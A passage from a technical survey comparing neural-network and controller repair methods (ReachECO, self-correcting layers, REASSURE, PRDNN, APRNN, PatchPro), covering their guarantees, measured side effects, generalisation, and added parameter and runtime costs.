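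The stored balls don't have this problem, because the membership test compares the received image with the stored clean ones. It can therefore recognise an altered copy of a stored image without first receiving the clean version. This makes the reported 100% defence rate on these balls meaningful, but the rate applies only to altered copies of the stored images.

### Repairing a controller after a failed safety check

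Unlike a classifier's mistake, which is visible in its answer, a controller's mistake may cause harm only several steps later. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) address this problem with ReachECO, the method they present in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*.

One of their tests is a simplified cruise control, in which a car must not hit the car ahead. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds and can reduce the closing speed by up to 100 m/s per second, far more than a real car could. At a closing speed of 60 m/s, the car needs 60²/200 = 18 metres to avoid a collision. If it is 20 metres behind and brakes fully for one step, the distance falls to 14.5 metres and the closing speed to 50 m/s, at which 12.5 metres are enough. If it does not brake during that step, it is 14 metres behind, still closing at 60 m/s, and can no longer avoid a crash. The repair therefore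 has to change the action at 20 metres, although the crash happens several steps later.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the possible states into a grid of cells and assign one fixed action to each cell. A verifier starts from a set of initial states and calculates boxes that are certain to contain every state the system can reach at each step. If a box touches the unsafe set, ReachECO looks for other actions from the previous states that would have avoided the unsafe set. If there are none, it goes back another step and searches one step further ahead.

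Different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore searches for one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, favoring solutions close to the original controller. The new actions can lead to states that the verifier has not yet checked, so it reruns from the earliest affected step.

The repaired controller computes

π′(x) = π(x) + the sum of g_q(x) · Δ_q over all repaired cells q,

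where π is the original controller, g_q is 1 inside cell q and 0 elsewhere, and Δ_q is a fixed correction. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that are digital circuits, and they add the corrections as a small extra circuit. The original circuit already compares each input with the thresholds that separate the cells. The gate for a cell only has to combine some of these results with a logical AND. It then selects the cell's correction from a small memory, and the circuit adds this number to the controller's output. If no gate is on, the correction is 0. The extra circuit works in parallel with the controller and causes no additional delay.

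The table gives circuit size as a number of lookup tables, the basic components of a reprogrammable chip. Each lookup table computes a function of up to six bits. The cruise-control figures are averages over five controllers. "Losing states" are states from which a crash is unavoidable.

| Task | Repaired cells | Size of controller | Size of added circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, losing states known | 91 | 1,273 | 129 |
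| Cruise control, losing states unknown | 153 | 1,273 | 211 |
| Steering a car around obstacles | 39 | 1,969 | 76 |
| Spacecraft docking, controller 1 | 5 | 6,860 | 50 |
| Spacecraft docking, controller 2 | 0 | 6,894 | 0 |
| Spacecraft docking, controller 3 | 3,309 | 6,878 | 6,415 |

Before its repair, the third docking controller broke the safety rule in about a quarter of the simulated runs that started in the region the repair had to make safe. The repair changed less than 0.001% of the controller's cells but nearly doubled its size.

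Kresse and colleagues prove that if ReachECO returns a controller, no path from the initial states reaches the unsafe set within the number of steps checked. If the set of reachable states stops growing, the guarantee holds for unlimited time. The guarantee relies on an accurate mathematical model of how the system moves. They also prove that the procedure always ends, and that it finds a repair if some controller on the same grid would pass the verifier's check and the search tries that controller's actions. Trying every action is usually too slow, so ReachECO may report "unknown" even though a repair exists.

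All five cruise controllers, which had crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs before the repair, passed the check for unlimited time after it. The steering controller had no accidents in 1,000 runs but still failed verification. Changing 39 of its cells may have prevented rare accidents, or those cells may have been harmless already, because the verifier's boxes also contain states that the car can never reach. These systems have only two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues regard larger systems as the main challenge.

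ReachECO resembles a shield, a program that monitors a running controller and overrides dangerous actions. But ReachECO does the safety reasoning in advance, so the running system needs only the stored corrections.

### Enforcing a rule on every output

PatchPro needs a list of balls, and ReachECO needs a list of cells. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) instead adds a final layer that checks every output against the specification and corrects it if necessary. The layer needs no counterexamples, and its guarantee holds for any weights, even after retraining.

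Each rule consists of a condition on the input and a requirement on the order of the scores. The condition can be any test a program can decide. The requirement combines comparisons such as "score 1 is below score 2" with "and" and "or". For example, one ACAS Xu rule applies when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, and it forbids "clear of conflict" from being the top advisory. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties fit this format. The tenth limits the value of a score instead of its rank.

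Suppose this rule applies, and "clear of conflict" scores 9, "weak left" scores 7 and the other advisories score lower. Leino and colleagues treat the highest score as the best, so the output violates the rule. Swapping the 9 and the 7 corrects the output and keeps the other advisories in the same order. The rule doesn't specify which turn is right, so the new advisory is just the one that originally had the second-highest score, and it may also be wrong.

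Leino and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the original top class whenever the rules allow it. The correction can therefore lower accuracy only where the rules forbid the right answer. If the rules contradict one another for some input, the layer gives no answer. For example, if one rule requires score 0 to be below score 1 for x up to 0.5, and another requires the opposite for x from 0.5 upwards, the layer abstains at x = 0.5. An aircraft would need a fallback for such inputs, since Leino and colleagues argue that ACAS Xu cannot simply stop.

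The amount of computation the layer needs depends on the rules and the number of classes, not on the size of the network. Finding an order that satisfies the rules is NP-complete in the worst case, but the layer added less than a millisecond in the three benchmarks tested.

PatchPro's stored balls also fit this format, with the condition that the image lies in the ball and the requirement that the right class scores highest. A self-correcting layer could therefore guarantee robustness on those balls, even for VGG19 or ResNet18, without DeepPoly or sampled ranges.

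A rule about single states can still fail after ACAS Xu combines the scores of several possible states. Suppose two states are equally likely. In the first, the scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left" and "weak right" are 9, 10 and 0, and in the second they are 9, 0 and 10. Both obey the rule, but the averages are 9, 5 and 5, so the system chooses "clear of conflict". The same can happen after any repair that enforces the rule one state at a time. Preventing it would require checking the combined scores.

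### Jumps at the edge of the gate

In the one-pixel example, the repaired gap is −0.6 at x = 0.4, so the answer is right. Just below 0.4, the input is outside the ball, so the patch is off, the gap jumps back to 0.4 and the answer is wrong. PatchPro's assignment rule does not help, because the original prediction there is wrong and would switch on patches for the wrong class. An attacker who can change the pixel by slightly more than r can therefore still cause the original error.

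A self-correcting layer causes a similar jump where a rule begins to apply. With the scores above, "clear of conflict" falls from 9 to 7 and "weak left" rises from 7 to 9 as soon as the intruder enters the specified range. Inside that range, a layer that corrects by exchanging scores causes no jump where the network first violates the rule, because the two scores are nearly equal there. If "clear of conflict" exceeds "weak left" by 0.001, the exchange changes each score by 0.001.

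ReachECO's controllers jump at the borders between cells even before the repair, so the corrections change only the size of some jumps. The verifier includes these jumps in its check, which would fail if one could lead to a crash. But the check does not cover comfort or wear. A car near a border could keep switching between hard braking and coasting without violating the safety specification.

Code could also remove the jump by fading the correction over a narrow strip, as REASSURE does. Unlike a ReLU network, code can multiply the correction by the gate's value, so the output follows a straight line from the corrected value to the original one. This nearly eliminates the error that REASSURE can cause in networks with several outputs. In the two-output example from the previous section, REASSURE's patch broke the rule y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 0 by about 2. Multiplying over the same strip reduces the violation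 to at most 0.003, and adding a small margin to the linear program would remove it. The output would still change steeply across the strip.

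## How far each repair spreads: measured side effects and generalisation

A gated patch leaves the network's output unchanged wherever the gate is off. A weight edit has no such guarantee, so researchers have to measure how far its effects spread. Nearly all the measurements come from teams comparing their own tool with rivals. Each team chose its own networks, faulty inputs and settings, so the same method can look harmless in one paper and very harmful in another.

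### A hundred repaired digits

Three teams have tested both patches and weight edits by repairing 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

Fu and Li repaired ordinary errors in a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, which classifies 98.0% of the 10,000 test digits correctly. They used four methods to repair the network on 100 of the digits it got wrong. Accuracy on the test set rose to 99.0% with REASSURE and with full retraining. It fell to 96.1% with PRDNN, which edited the first hidden layer, and to 81.9% with fine-tuning.

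The 100 repaired digits are part of the test set, so repairing them raises test accuracy by one percentage point. REASSURE gained exactly that much. With 10, 20 and 50 repaired digits, it gained 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 points, which also matches the repaired digits alone. To within rounding, it had no net effect on the other digits. PRDNN lost 1.9 points overall even with the one-point gain from the repaired digits, so it lost about 2.9 points on the others.

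Retraining did slightly better than REASSURE with 20 and 50 digits, so anyone who still has the training data may not need a special repair method to protect accuracy. The fine-tuning results are erratic, with accuracy at 67.0% after 50 digits but 81.9% after 100, which suggests poor settings. Sotoudeh and Thakur's fine-tuning did far less damage with the better of its two learning rates.

Tao and colleagues repaired errors on foggy digits, and *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* repaired errors on digits that an attack had altered by up to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3 per pixel. The table gives the drawdown in percentage points after 100 repairs. The top row excludes the digits used for repair.

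| Network | Repaired digits | PRDNN | APRNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 256 units | ordinary errors | 2.9 | not tested | 0 |
| 3 layers, 100 units wide | foggy | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 9 layers, 100 units wide | foggy | 9.6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 9 layers, 200 units wide | foggy | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Small fully connected | attacked, 0.05 | 25.8 | 29.6 | 0 |
| Small fully connected | attacked, 0.3 | 74.1 | 61.5 | 0 |
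| Large fully connected | attacked, 0.05 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Large fully connected | attacked, 0.3 | 31.8 | 56.6 | 0 |
| Convolutional | attacked, 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Convolutional | attacked, 0.3 | 38.8 | 5.0 | 0 |

REASSURE's zero drawdown results are convincing because two of the three teams that reported them were promoting a rival tool. PatchPro's patches also had zero drawdown in all the attack experiments.

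The side effects of weight edits depend at least as much on the network and the repaired images as on the method. PRDNN's loss ranges from 0.7 to 74.1 points. APRNN did less damage than PRDNN in all three foggy-image tests, which APRNN's developers ran, but more on the large fully connected network.

Strongly attacked digits are the hardest to repair without side effects. This is probably because a successful attack gives a digit hidden values typical of the wrong class, so an edit that moves it back to the right class tends to move genuine members of the wrong class too. The same pattern appears with photographs. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, APRNN repaired attacked photographs in a VGG19 classifier with ten classes and an accuracy of 93.4%. Repairing 50 photographs lowered accuracy by 14.2 points. Repairing 1,000 photographs with twice the attack radius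 lowered it by 82.1 points, to barely better than guessing. When Tao and colleagues repaired 50 naturally misclassified photographs in a VGG19 with 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

Some of the APRNN results on attacked digits look wrong. In more than half of the settings for the small fully connected network, APRNN repaired none of the listed digits but still lowered accuracy by 48 to 84 points. A correct run either repairs every listed input or reports failure, so these results suggest a fault in the software or in how the experimenters used it. The APRNN figures in the table come from runs that repaired all 100 digits.

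### Collision avoidance, watermarks and photographs

On the HCAS network, a simplified collision-avoidance system, Fu and Li repaired all 87 faulty linear regions. REASSURE lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. PRDNN lowered it to 85.6% when editing the first hidden layer and to 70.5% when editing a layer near the output. The accuracies after repair were measured on the training data because there was no separate test data.

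They also counted how many of 79 correct linear regions each repair broke. In these regions the intruder approaches from the right, and the correct advisory is "strong left".

| Repaired regions | REASSURE | PRDNN, first hidden layer | PRDNN, layer near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| 20 | 0% | 8% | 66% |
| 50 | 0% | 8% | 66% |
| 87 | 0% | 0% | 66% |

This is a reasonable test for a weight edit, which can affect any part of the input space, but an easy one for a patch, because the 79 regions lie on the other side of the aircraft from the repaired ones. A patch would be most likely to cause damage in neighbouring regions, where its correction fades out, and the count does not cover those.

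The watermark experiment used a digit classifier that Goldberger and colleagues had trained to give odd answers on 100 secret images. Its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 96.8% however many of the 100 answers REASSURE changed. With Goldberger and colleagues' edits, accuracy fell to 87.5% after one changed answer, 57.1% after five and 6.7% after 25. Fu and Li could not run the original code, so they measured Goldberger and colleagues' published repaired networks. These figures correspond to the edits that minimise the largest single weight change, which did more damage than those that minimise the sum of the changes.

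Fu and Li also tested a patch that starts from a hidden layer. They used a version of AlexNet, a photograph classifier, with about 60 million parameters and ten classes. The faulty inputs were unaltered photographs from a collection that image classifiers tend to get wrong. For comparison, they ran PRDNN on the last layer, which amounts to an ordinary weight edit. Before repair, the network's accuracy was 83.1%.

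| Repaired photographs | Hidden-layer patch | Last-layer edit | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.5% | 82.1% | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| 20 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 68.5% |
| 50 | 81.3% | 68.9% | 82.1% | 66.9% |

With 20 and 50 photographs to correct, retraining kept more accuracy than the patch, but it corrected only 96% of the 50. The patch lost up to 1.8 points of accuracy, whereas patches that started from the input lost none on digits. This loss is expected when a patch starts from a hidden layer instead.

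After 20 repairs with the patch, the largest change in any class probability averaged only 0.0012 per validation photograph, which is hard to explain. At least 1.8% of those photographs must have gone from correctly classified to misclassified, so their probabilities can have changed by at most about 0.07 on average. For changes that small to alter the predictions, the top two classes would have to have been nearly tied in almost all of these photographs, which seems unlikely.

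### Errors that were not on the repair list

Someone who repairs 100 foggy digits usually wants the network to classify other foggy digits correctly too. Tao and colleagues tested this with 9,000 foggy digits left out of the repair. REASSURE did not improve accuracy on these digits for any of the three networks, the same result as a lookup table. The weight edits did improve it, but they lost some accuracy on clean digits.

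Whether such a repair is worthwhile depends on how common fog is. If a share p of images is foggy, overall accuracy changes by p × gain − (1 − p) × loss. This is positive when p exceeds loss / (loss + gain), the break-even share in the last column.

| Network | Method | Lost on clean digits (points) | Gained on foggy digits (points) | Break-even share of foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | APRNN | 1.28 | 31.53 | 3.9% |
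| 3 × 100 | PRDNN | 2.13 | 23.34 | 8.4% |
| 9 × 100 | APRNN | 2.72 | 19.13 | 12.4% |
| 9 × 100 | PRDNN | 9.55 | 9.18 | 51% |
| 9 × 200 | APRNN | 1.38 | 24.69 | 5.3% |
| 9 × 200 | PRDNN | 3.92 | 6.55 | 37% |

On the 9 × 100 network, PRDNN's repair would improve overall accuracy only if more than half of all images were foggy. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which would be wrong for most safety systems. Even after the best repair, the network misclassified about half of the foggy digits, because its accuracy on them had started below 20%.

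Tao and colleagues also tried the other methods on the five polytopes of rotated foggy eights from their lookup test. Before repair, the network classified about 36% of rotated foggy eights correctly. APRNN raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on other eights and by 64 points on the original five at intermediate angles. PRDNN, which could repair only two-dimensional samples of the polytopes, raised it by 54 and 61.5 points. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean digits. REASSURE patched 500 linear regions inside the polytopes but did not improve accuracy, even on the original five eights turned by a few degrees.

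These gains may overstate how well the repair generalises, because every image in the generalisation tests was an "8". A network that had learned to classify any foggy digit as an "8" would score just as well, and the clean digits would not reveal the problem. Testing other foggy digits would have shown whether this had happened.

APRNN repaired two large photograph classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19, on 50 foggy photographs. Accuracy on the same photographs with lighter and heavier fog rose by 19 points in ResNet152 and 23 points in VGG19, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.3 and 0.02 points respectively. This generalisation is narrow, since the test changed only the amount of fog. PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks.

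*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* measured generalisation over shorter distances, using ten new attacked versions of each repaired digit within the same radius of the clean image. After repair with REASSURE, the two fully connected networks classified 7% to 11% of these versions correctly at a radius of 0.05, and at most about 3% at larger radii. They classified 22% to 63% correctly after repair with PRDNN and 9% to 68% with APRNN, depending on the settings. With PatchPro, they classified 100% correctly, because its gate switches on the same patch for every image within the radius.

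REASSURE did better on the convolutional network, with 46% to 51% at the smallest radius, but these scores measure accuracy after the repair rather than improvement. CARE, which searches for new weights for the units it identifies as responsible for an error, scored 27% to 29% in the same settings even though it corrected none of the listed digits. Much of REASSURE's score on this network is therefore probably unrelated to its patches.

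### The trade-off between locality and generalisation

All of these results for REASSURE occur because its patch covers only one linear region. The 3 × 100 network has 200 hidden units. If a second foggy digit differs from the repaired one in the state of even one unit, it lies in a different region, where the patch is at most fading out. Two images of different digits will almost always differ in many units, so a patch confined to one region cannot correct the same kind of error elsewhere.

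A weight edit changes the output for any input that uses the edited weights. Foggy digits produce similar hidden values, so an edit that corrects some of them often corrects others. Clean digits use many of the same weights, so the edit also changes their scores. A better method can still generalise more with smaller side effects. On all three foggy-digit networks, APRNN gained more accuracy on foggy digits than PRDNN and lost less on clean ones.

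Confining repairs to the faulty regions is less of a drawback when a network has few inputs. HCAS has only three, so Fu and Li could list every faulty linear region and patch them all, which left no similar errors to generalise to. Image classifiers have far too many regions for this.

Fu and Li treat a small change near a repaired digit as an advantage. In their test with 100 digits, class probabilities at random points near the repaired digits changed by 0.25 on average with REASSURE, 0.51 with PRDNN and 0.85 with retraining. But if the network misclassifies a digit, it probably misclassifies most of the points around it too. Those outputs should also change, so the larger change may be the better repair.

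A hidden-layer patch is a possible compromise. Fu and Li expect such patches to generalise better but leave testing this to future work. Their AlexNet experiment measured the accuracy lost on other photographs but not the accuracy gained on similar faulty ones.

### Conflicting results on ACAS Xu

One experiment contradicts all other evidence on REASSURE's side effects. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* repaired property φ2 in 35 ACAS Xu networks, using 500 counterexamples for each, then counted how many of 5,000 other inputs per network received a different decision than before.

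| Method | Decisions changed | Further counterexamples corrected |
|---|---|---|
| PatchPro | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ART | 5.2% | 100.0% |
| CARE | 13.4% | 95.5% |
| REASSURE | 85.1% | 92.2% |
| PRDNN | 88.8% | 97.3% |

ART retrains the network with a verifier's bounds as the training loss. The figures are averages, and individual networks vary widely. REASSURE changed 27% of the decisions in one network and 97% in another. On average, the networks repaired with REASSURE and PRDNN agreed with the original less often than a network that picked one of the five advisories at random, which would agree about 20% of the time.

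In Fu and Li's own HCAS test, REASSURE changed accuracy by 0.1 points. The HCAS network is smaller and has fewer inputs than the network in the later test. Fu and Li also patched a complete list of faulty regions, whereas the later test patched only the regions around sampled counterexamples. These differences should not matter if the patch works as designed, because it then has no effect on regions that do not touch the repaired ones.

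The paper does not say where the 5,000 test inputs came from. Inputs from the area where φ2 applies might explain the result, since a repair is supposed to change the output there, but PatchPro's result suggests that they came from elsewhere. PatchPro's patch was as large as the original network and active throughout that area, yet it changed no decisions in any of the 35 networks. It would probably have changed at least a few if many of the test inputs had been in the area.

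So REASSURE's patches were probably active far from the faulty regions. Two settings could cause this. If γ is too small, the strip around each region becomes wide enough to cover many other regions. If K is smaller than the correction at some distant input, the patch stays partly on there. This can happen when K is calculated for too narrow a range of inputs, because a correction calculated for a tiny region can become very large far away from it. The paper doesn't report either value.

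REASSURE's high score on further ACAS Xu counterexamples fits this explanation. It corrected 92.2% of them, but at most 11% of the new attacks on the fully connected digit networks. The ACAS Xu score might be high because the φ2 violations fall into a few linear regions, but patches that spread too far would produce the same score.

The way the experiment counted decisions may also account for much of PRDNN's figure. The paper defines a network's decision as the class with the highest score, but ACAS Xu follows the advisory with the lowest score. If the experiment used the paper's definition, it counted changes in the worst-rated advisory, not in the advice an aircraft would receive. Property φ2 requires that the worst-rated advisory not be "clear of conflict", and a weight edit that enforced this could easily change the worst-rated advisory for many other inputs. Under either definition,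 a working patch would leave decisions on distant inputs unchanged.

Nobody seems to have published an explanation for the ACAS Xu figure. The same paper found zero drawdown for REASSURE on digits, so a faulty set-up is a more likely cause than a weakness of patches in general. Rerunning the test with larger values of γ and K would show whether this is right.

Tao and colleagues report much milder side effects for PRDNN on the ACAS Xu network N2,9. They repaired violations of five safety properties in 24 small boxes and gave PRDNN 1,368 sample points from those boxes. Of about 284 million inputs that had satisfied the properties, 0.45% violated them after PRDNN's repair and 0.60% after APRNN's. In the φ2 test, PRDNN changed 94.9% of the same network's decisions. Both results can be true, because a changed advisory may still be safe.

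APRNN's 0.60% amounts to 1.7 million new violations. The repair also corrected all 169,625 violating inputs that Tao and colleagues had collected outside the boxes. They do not say whether they sampled both sets at the same density. If they did, the repair introduced about ten times as many violations outside the boxes as it removed there. APRNN's larger repair of the same network avoids this problem by covering the whole area where the properties apply.

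### Repair time

The table shows how many seconds each method took to repair 100 digits. The top three rows come from Tao and colleagues, and the others from *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* with an attack radius of 0.05.

| Network | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE | PatchPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 5 | 187 | 490 | not tested |
| 9 × 100 | 92 | 11 | 1,503 | not tested |
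| 9 × 200 | 372 | 15 | 15,356 | not tested |
| Small fully connected | 10 | 81 | 763 | 25 |
| Large fully connected | 24 | 171 | 3,674 | 29 |
| Convolutional | 99 | 5 | 911 | 23 |

REASSURE was the slowest in every row. It solves a separate problem for each region, so its time grows in proportion to the number of repairs. On the small fully connected network, it took 381 seconds for 50 digits and 3,812 for 500. On the two larger networks, it ran out of time or memory with 500 digits. The separate problems could run in parallel on several machines.

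REASSURE is fast when there are few inputs. It repaired the 87 HCAS regions in 2.5 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for PRDNN. Most of PRDNN's time went on listing the corners of the regions. PRDNN's code has no tool for this, so Fu and Li used an existing software library. Solving PRDNN's linear program took only 0.7 seconds.

### An independent comparison

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests 16 repair methods under one set-up and does not promote a method of its own. Its survey lists PRDNN and APRNN, but its experiments include neither. REASSURE is one of two methods tested in the "layer-level" group, whose methods repair particular layers or change the architecture. The other uses a verifier to search for small weight changes, and searches only one part of the network to save time.

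The layer-level group corrected the fewest errors. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network corrected the most and raised accuracy the most. This agrees with retraining's good results in Fu and Li's experiments and with REASSURE's lack of generalisation, though a group of two very different methods is weak evidence about patches in particular. All the methods became less effective as networks grew larger and more complex.

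You and colleagues also measured backward compatibility, the share of previously correct answers that a repair makes wrong. Drawdown can hide these new errors because it subtracts new correct answers from them. A repair that breaks 200 answers and corrects 200 others has zero drawdown, but users who relied on the first 200 would notice the errors. No method achieved the best repair performance while also improving accuracy and avoiding harm to robustness, fairness or backward compatibility.

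Practitioners reportedly distrust published repair results, partly because some experiments repair images from the test set and then measure accuracy on that same set. Fu and Li's digit experiment does this, which is why REASSURE appears to improve accuracy there.

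## Added parameters and the cost of running the repaired network

The designs also differ in how much they add to the network. Extra parameters take up memory, and extra multiplications make the network slower on each input.

Fu and Li's digit classifier is a convenient baseline for comparing repairs. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs, which gives 268,800 weights and 522 biases, or 269,322 parameters in all. It performs one multiplication per weight for each image. A direct weight edit changes neither the number of parameters nor the number of multiplications.

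### What a second channel costs

Sotoudeh and Thakur define a decoupled network with two sets of weights for every layer, so a literal implementation has twice as many parameters. But only the edited layer needs a second set, and the layers before it can run once for both channels. The later layers have the same weights in both channels but must run twice because they receive different values. The output layer is an exception because it has no units to switch, so the activation channel can stop before it.

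If w_i is the number of weights in layer i and the repair edits hidden layer j of a network with L layers, the extra multiplications are therefore

w_j + w_(j+1) + … + w_(L−1).

For the digit classifier, this gives:

| Edited layer | Extra parameters | Extra multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 200,960 (75%) | 266,240 (99%) |
| Second hidden layer | 65,792 (24%) | 65,536 (24%) |
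| Output layer | 0 | 0 |

These costs are the same whether the repair covers one input or a thousand.

### The size of a REASSURE patch

A REASSURE patch consists of a linear correction and a gate with one ramp for each face of the faulty region. With n inputs, c outputs and m faces, the correction has (n + 1)c parameters and the gate has (n + 1)m. Adding the constant K gives

(n + 1)(m + c) + 1.

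Tao and colleagues use this formula with one face for every hidden unit. The digit classifier has 512 hidden units, so one patch has 785 × 522 + 1 = 409,771 parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the whole network. It is this large because it describes every face in terms of the pixels. A unit in the second hidden layer has 256 incoming weights, but its face needs 784.

Many faces are redundant because the other faces already enclose the region. Fu and Li note that a linear program can test each face for redundancy, and redundant faces can be removed after the repair. On the HCAS network, this left an average of 3.28 out of 125 faces. A closed region in three dimensions has at least four faces, so the average must exclude some faces, presumably those at the limits of the input range, where the patch doesn't have to fade.

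Fu and Li report 66 added parameters per HCAS region, whereas the formula gives about 34, probably because each ramp and each output of the correction uses two ReLU units and they count the incoming weights of both. At 66 per region, the patches for about 45 regions have as many parameters as a second copy of the network, which has around 3,000. The 87 patches in their experiment add about 5,700. If an implementation stored the shared weights only once, it would take closer to 85 regions to match a second copy.

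Comparing patches with a full second copy of the network favors the patches, though. When PRDNN edits the first hidden layer of HCAS, it needs only 100 extra parameters, fewer than two patches add.

The next table shows how many patches it takes to match the size of the original network. Only the HCAS row excludes redundant faces.

| Network | Parameters | Faces per patch | Parameters per patch | Patches needed |
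|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | about 3,000 | 3.28 | 66 | 45 |
| ACAS Xu N2,9 | 13,305 | 300 | 1,831 | 7 |
| 3 × 100 digit network | 89,610 | 200 | 164,851 | less than 1 |
| 784-256-256-10 digit network | 269,322 | 512 | 409,771 | less than 1 |
| AlexNet, from a hidden layer | about 60 million | 512 | about 500,000 | 120 |

Removing redundant faces would shrink the patches in the middle rows, but Fu and Li report the saving only for HCAS, where it is 97%. Image networks have hundreds of inputs, so a smaller share of their faces may be redundant, and the saving may be much smaller.

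Most of a patch's weights recalculate sums that the original network already computes. The gate tests the state of every hidden unit, and these sums determine those states. If the patch fed the network's sums into its ramps instead of recalculating them from the pixels, the gate would need little more than one sign per hidden unit, and the whole patch would have about 8,400 parameters instead of 409,771. The repaired function would still be continuous, and a large enough γ would still keep the patch from affecting regions that do not touch the faulty one. Neither Fu and Li nor Tao and colleagues count patches this way. Reusing the sums requires access to the hidden values, which someone who receives the network as a sealed program may not have.

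### Starting from a hidden layer

Fu and Li instead reduce the size by starting the patch from a hidden layer. In AlexNet they chose a layer of 512 values, followed by another 512 hidden units, and each patch added about 500,000 parameters. They estimate that this is 0.1% of what a patch starting from the input would have needed, which implies about 500 million parameters for that larger patch. The formula gives 98 billion if there is one face for each of AlexNet's 650,000 units, so their estimate must exclude nearly all of the faces.

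The smaller patch is local only in the space of hidden values, and accuracy fell by up to 1.8 points in the AlexNet test. To repair the network on 50 photographs, the patches add about 25 million parameters, roughly 40% of the network's size. PRDNN's edit to the last layer added no parameters but left accuracy 12 points lower than the patches did. Which method is preferable depends on the device running the network.

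### Patches behind an external gate

Each PatchPro patch for digits is a single linear layer from the 784 pixels to the ten scores, so it has 785 × 10 = 7,850 parameters. About 34 patches have as many parameters as the 784-256-256-10 network. For larger image classifiers, *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* attaches each patch to the last layer's inputs, so the patch is as large as that layer. That is 5,130 parameters in a standard ResNet18 with ten classes and 409,800 in a standard ResNet152 with the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. On that ResNet152, 1,000 patches have about seven times as many parameters as the network. The paper also tried larger patches, which would have about 185,000 parameters each on ResNet18.

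Running time grows more slowly than the number of added parameters, because only the selected patches run. An input inside one ball needs one patch, which on ResNet152 adds a tiny fraction of the network's own computation. For an input outside the balls, PatchPro runs all the patches for the predicted class, about 100 if there are 1,000 balls and ten classes. On digit images, those 100 patches perform 784,000 multiplications, almost three times as many as the 784-256-256-10 network itself.

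Most of this work is avoidable. The sum of several linear patches is another linear patch, so one could add up the patches for each class in advance and run only the total. Ten totals would then be enough for all inputs outside the balls, though inputs inside the balls would still require the individual patches.

The gate also has to store the clean image at the centre of every ball, which for 1,000 digits means 784,000 pixel values. It has to check each new image against every ball, with up to two comparisons per pixel. It can reject a ball at the first pixel outside the limits, so most checks end early, especially if they start with pixels that vary a lot between digits.

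On ACAS Xu, the patch is as large as the network, so the repair doubles the memory needed. The gate needs only a few comparisons to check whether property φ2 applies, and the patch runs only when it does, so the average running time hardly rises. If the patch and the network run one after the other, the worst-case time roughly doubles, and a system with a fixed deadline has to allow for that.

### Measured running times

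Tao and colleagues timed the original 3 × 100 network and repaired versions of it on 10,000 digits, processed together on a graphics card. The original network and APRNN's repair each took 0.2 seconds, a lookup table for individual images took 0.26 seconds, and PRDNN's decoupled network took 0.35 seconds. None of these times depends on the number of repaired images.

The comparison is weak evidence about larger networks. Classifying 10,000 digits takes fewer than a billion multiplications, and a card like the one used performs trillions per second, so most of the 0.2 seconds must be overhead such as moving data and starting each step. PRDNN's 75% increase may therefore come largely from extra steps rather than extra arithmetic. The ratio could be quite different on a small processor that handles one input at a time.

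REASSURE's running time grew with every repaired image, because every patch runs for every input, even when its gate is zero. In the most extreme measurement, repairing 500 linear regions of the 9 × 100 network increased its parameters from 150,210 to 318,075,710, and classifying a single image then took one minute and 8 GB of memory.

The new size exactly matches the formula with one face for every hidden unit, so nobody had removed the redundant faces. The minute is also hard to explain by size alone, because 318 million parameters at four bytes each take up 1.3 GB, and a graphics card can multiply that many numbers in a few milliseconds.

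One possible cause is the way REASSURE stacks its patches. For each region, the formula uses the largest support value among that region and all later ones. With 500 regions, a program that recalculates these values each time evaluates 125,250 support networks, while one that stores them evaluates only 500. Finding the maxima one after another still takes 499 steps, but extra units working in parallel could reduce this to about nine. REASSURE's patches were impractical in the software tested, but a more careful implementation could be far faster.

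Lookup over whole regions was also slow, because it runs a linear-programming solver for each input. Tao and colleagues timed it on boxes with 32 corners. PatchPro's simpler check, which compares each input value with two limits, would have been enough for these boxes.

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* reports how long repairs take but not how long the repaired networks take to run.

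### Fixed hardware and compiled models

Before a network runs on a particular device, a compiler often turns it into a program with fixed array sizes and number formats. New weights can replace the old ones in such a program if they have the same shape and format. *Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?* (2026) describes software that checks weight edits written by a language model before running the edited model. The software confirms that the arrays have kept their shape and number format, that all values are finite, and that the edit stays within limits on its size and on the number of weights changed. If the edit fails a later validation step, the software restores the original weights.

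Even a direct edit may not fit into the compiled network. For example, some compilers delete weights that are zero, which leaves no place to store a new value if the edit makes one of those weights nonzero.

In a decoupled network, the on and off states of one channel control the other, which requires an operation that ordinary ReLU layers lack. General-purpose processors can do this with a comparison and a multiplication, but a chip built only for standard layers may not support it. REASSURE uses only ReLU units, so any hardware that can run the original type of network can in principle run the patched one. The program still has to be recompiled, and the device needs room for the patches.

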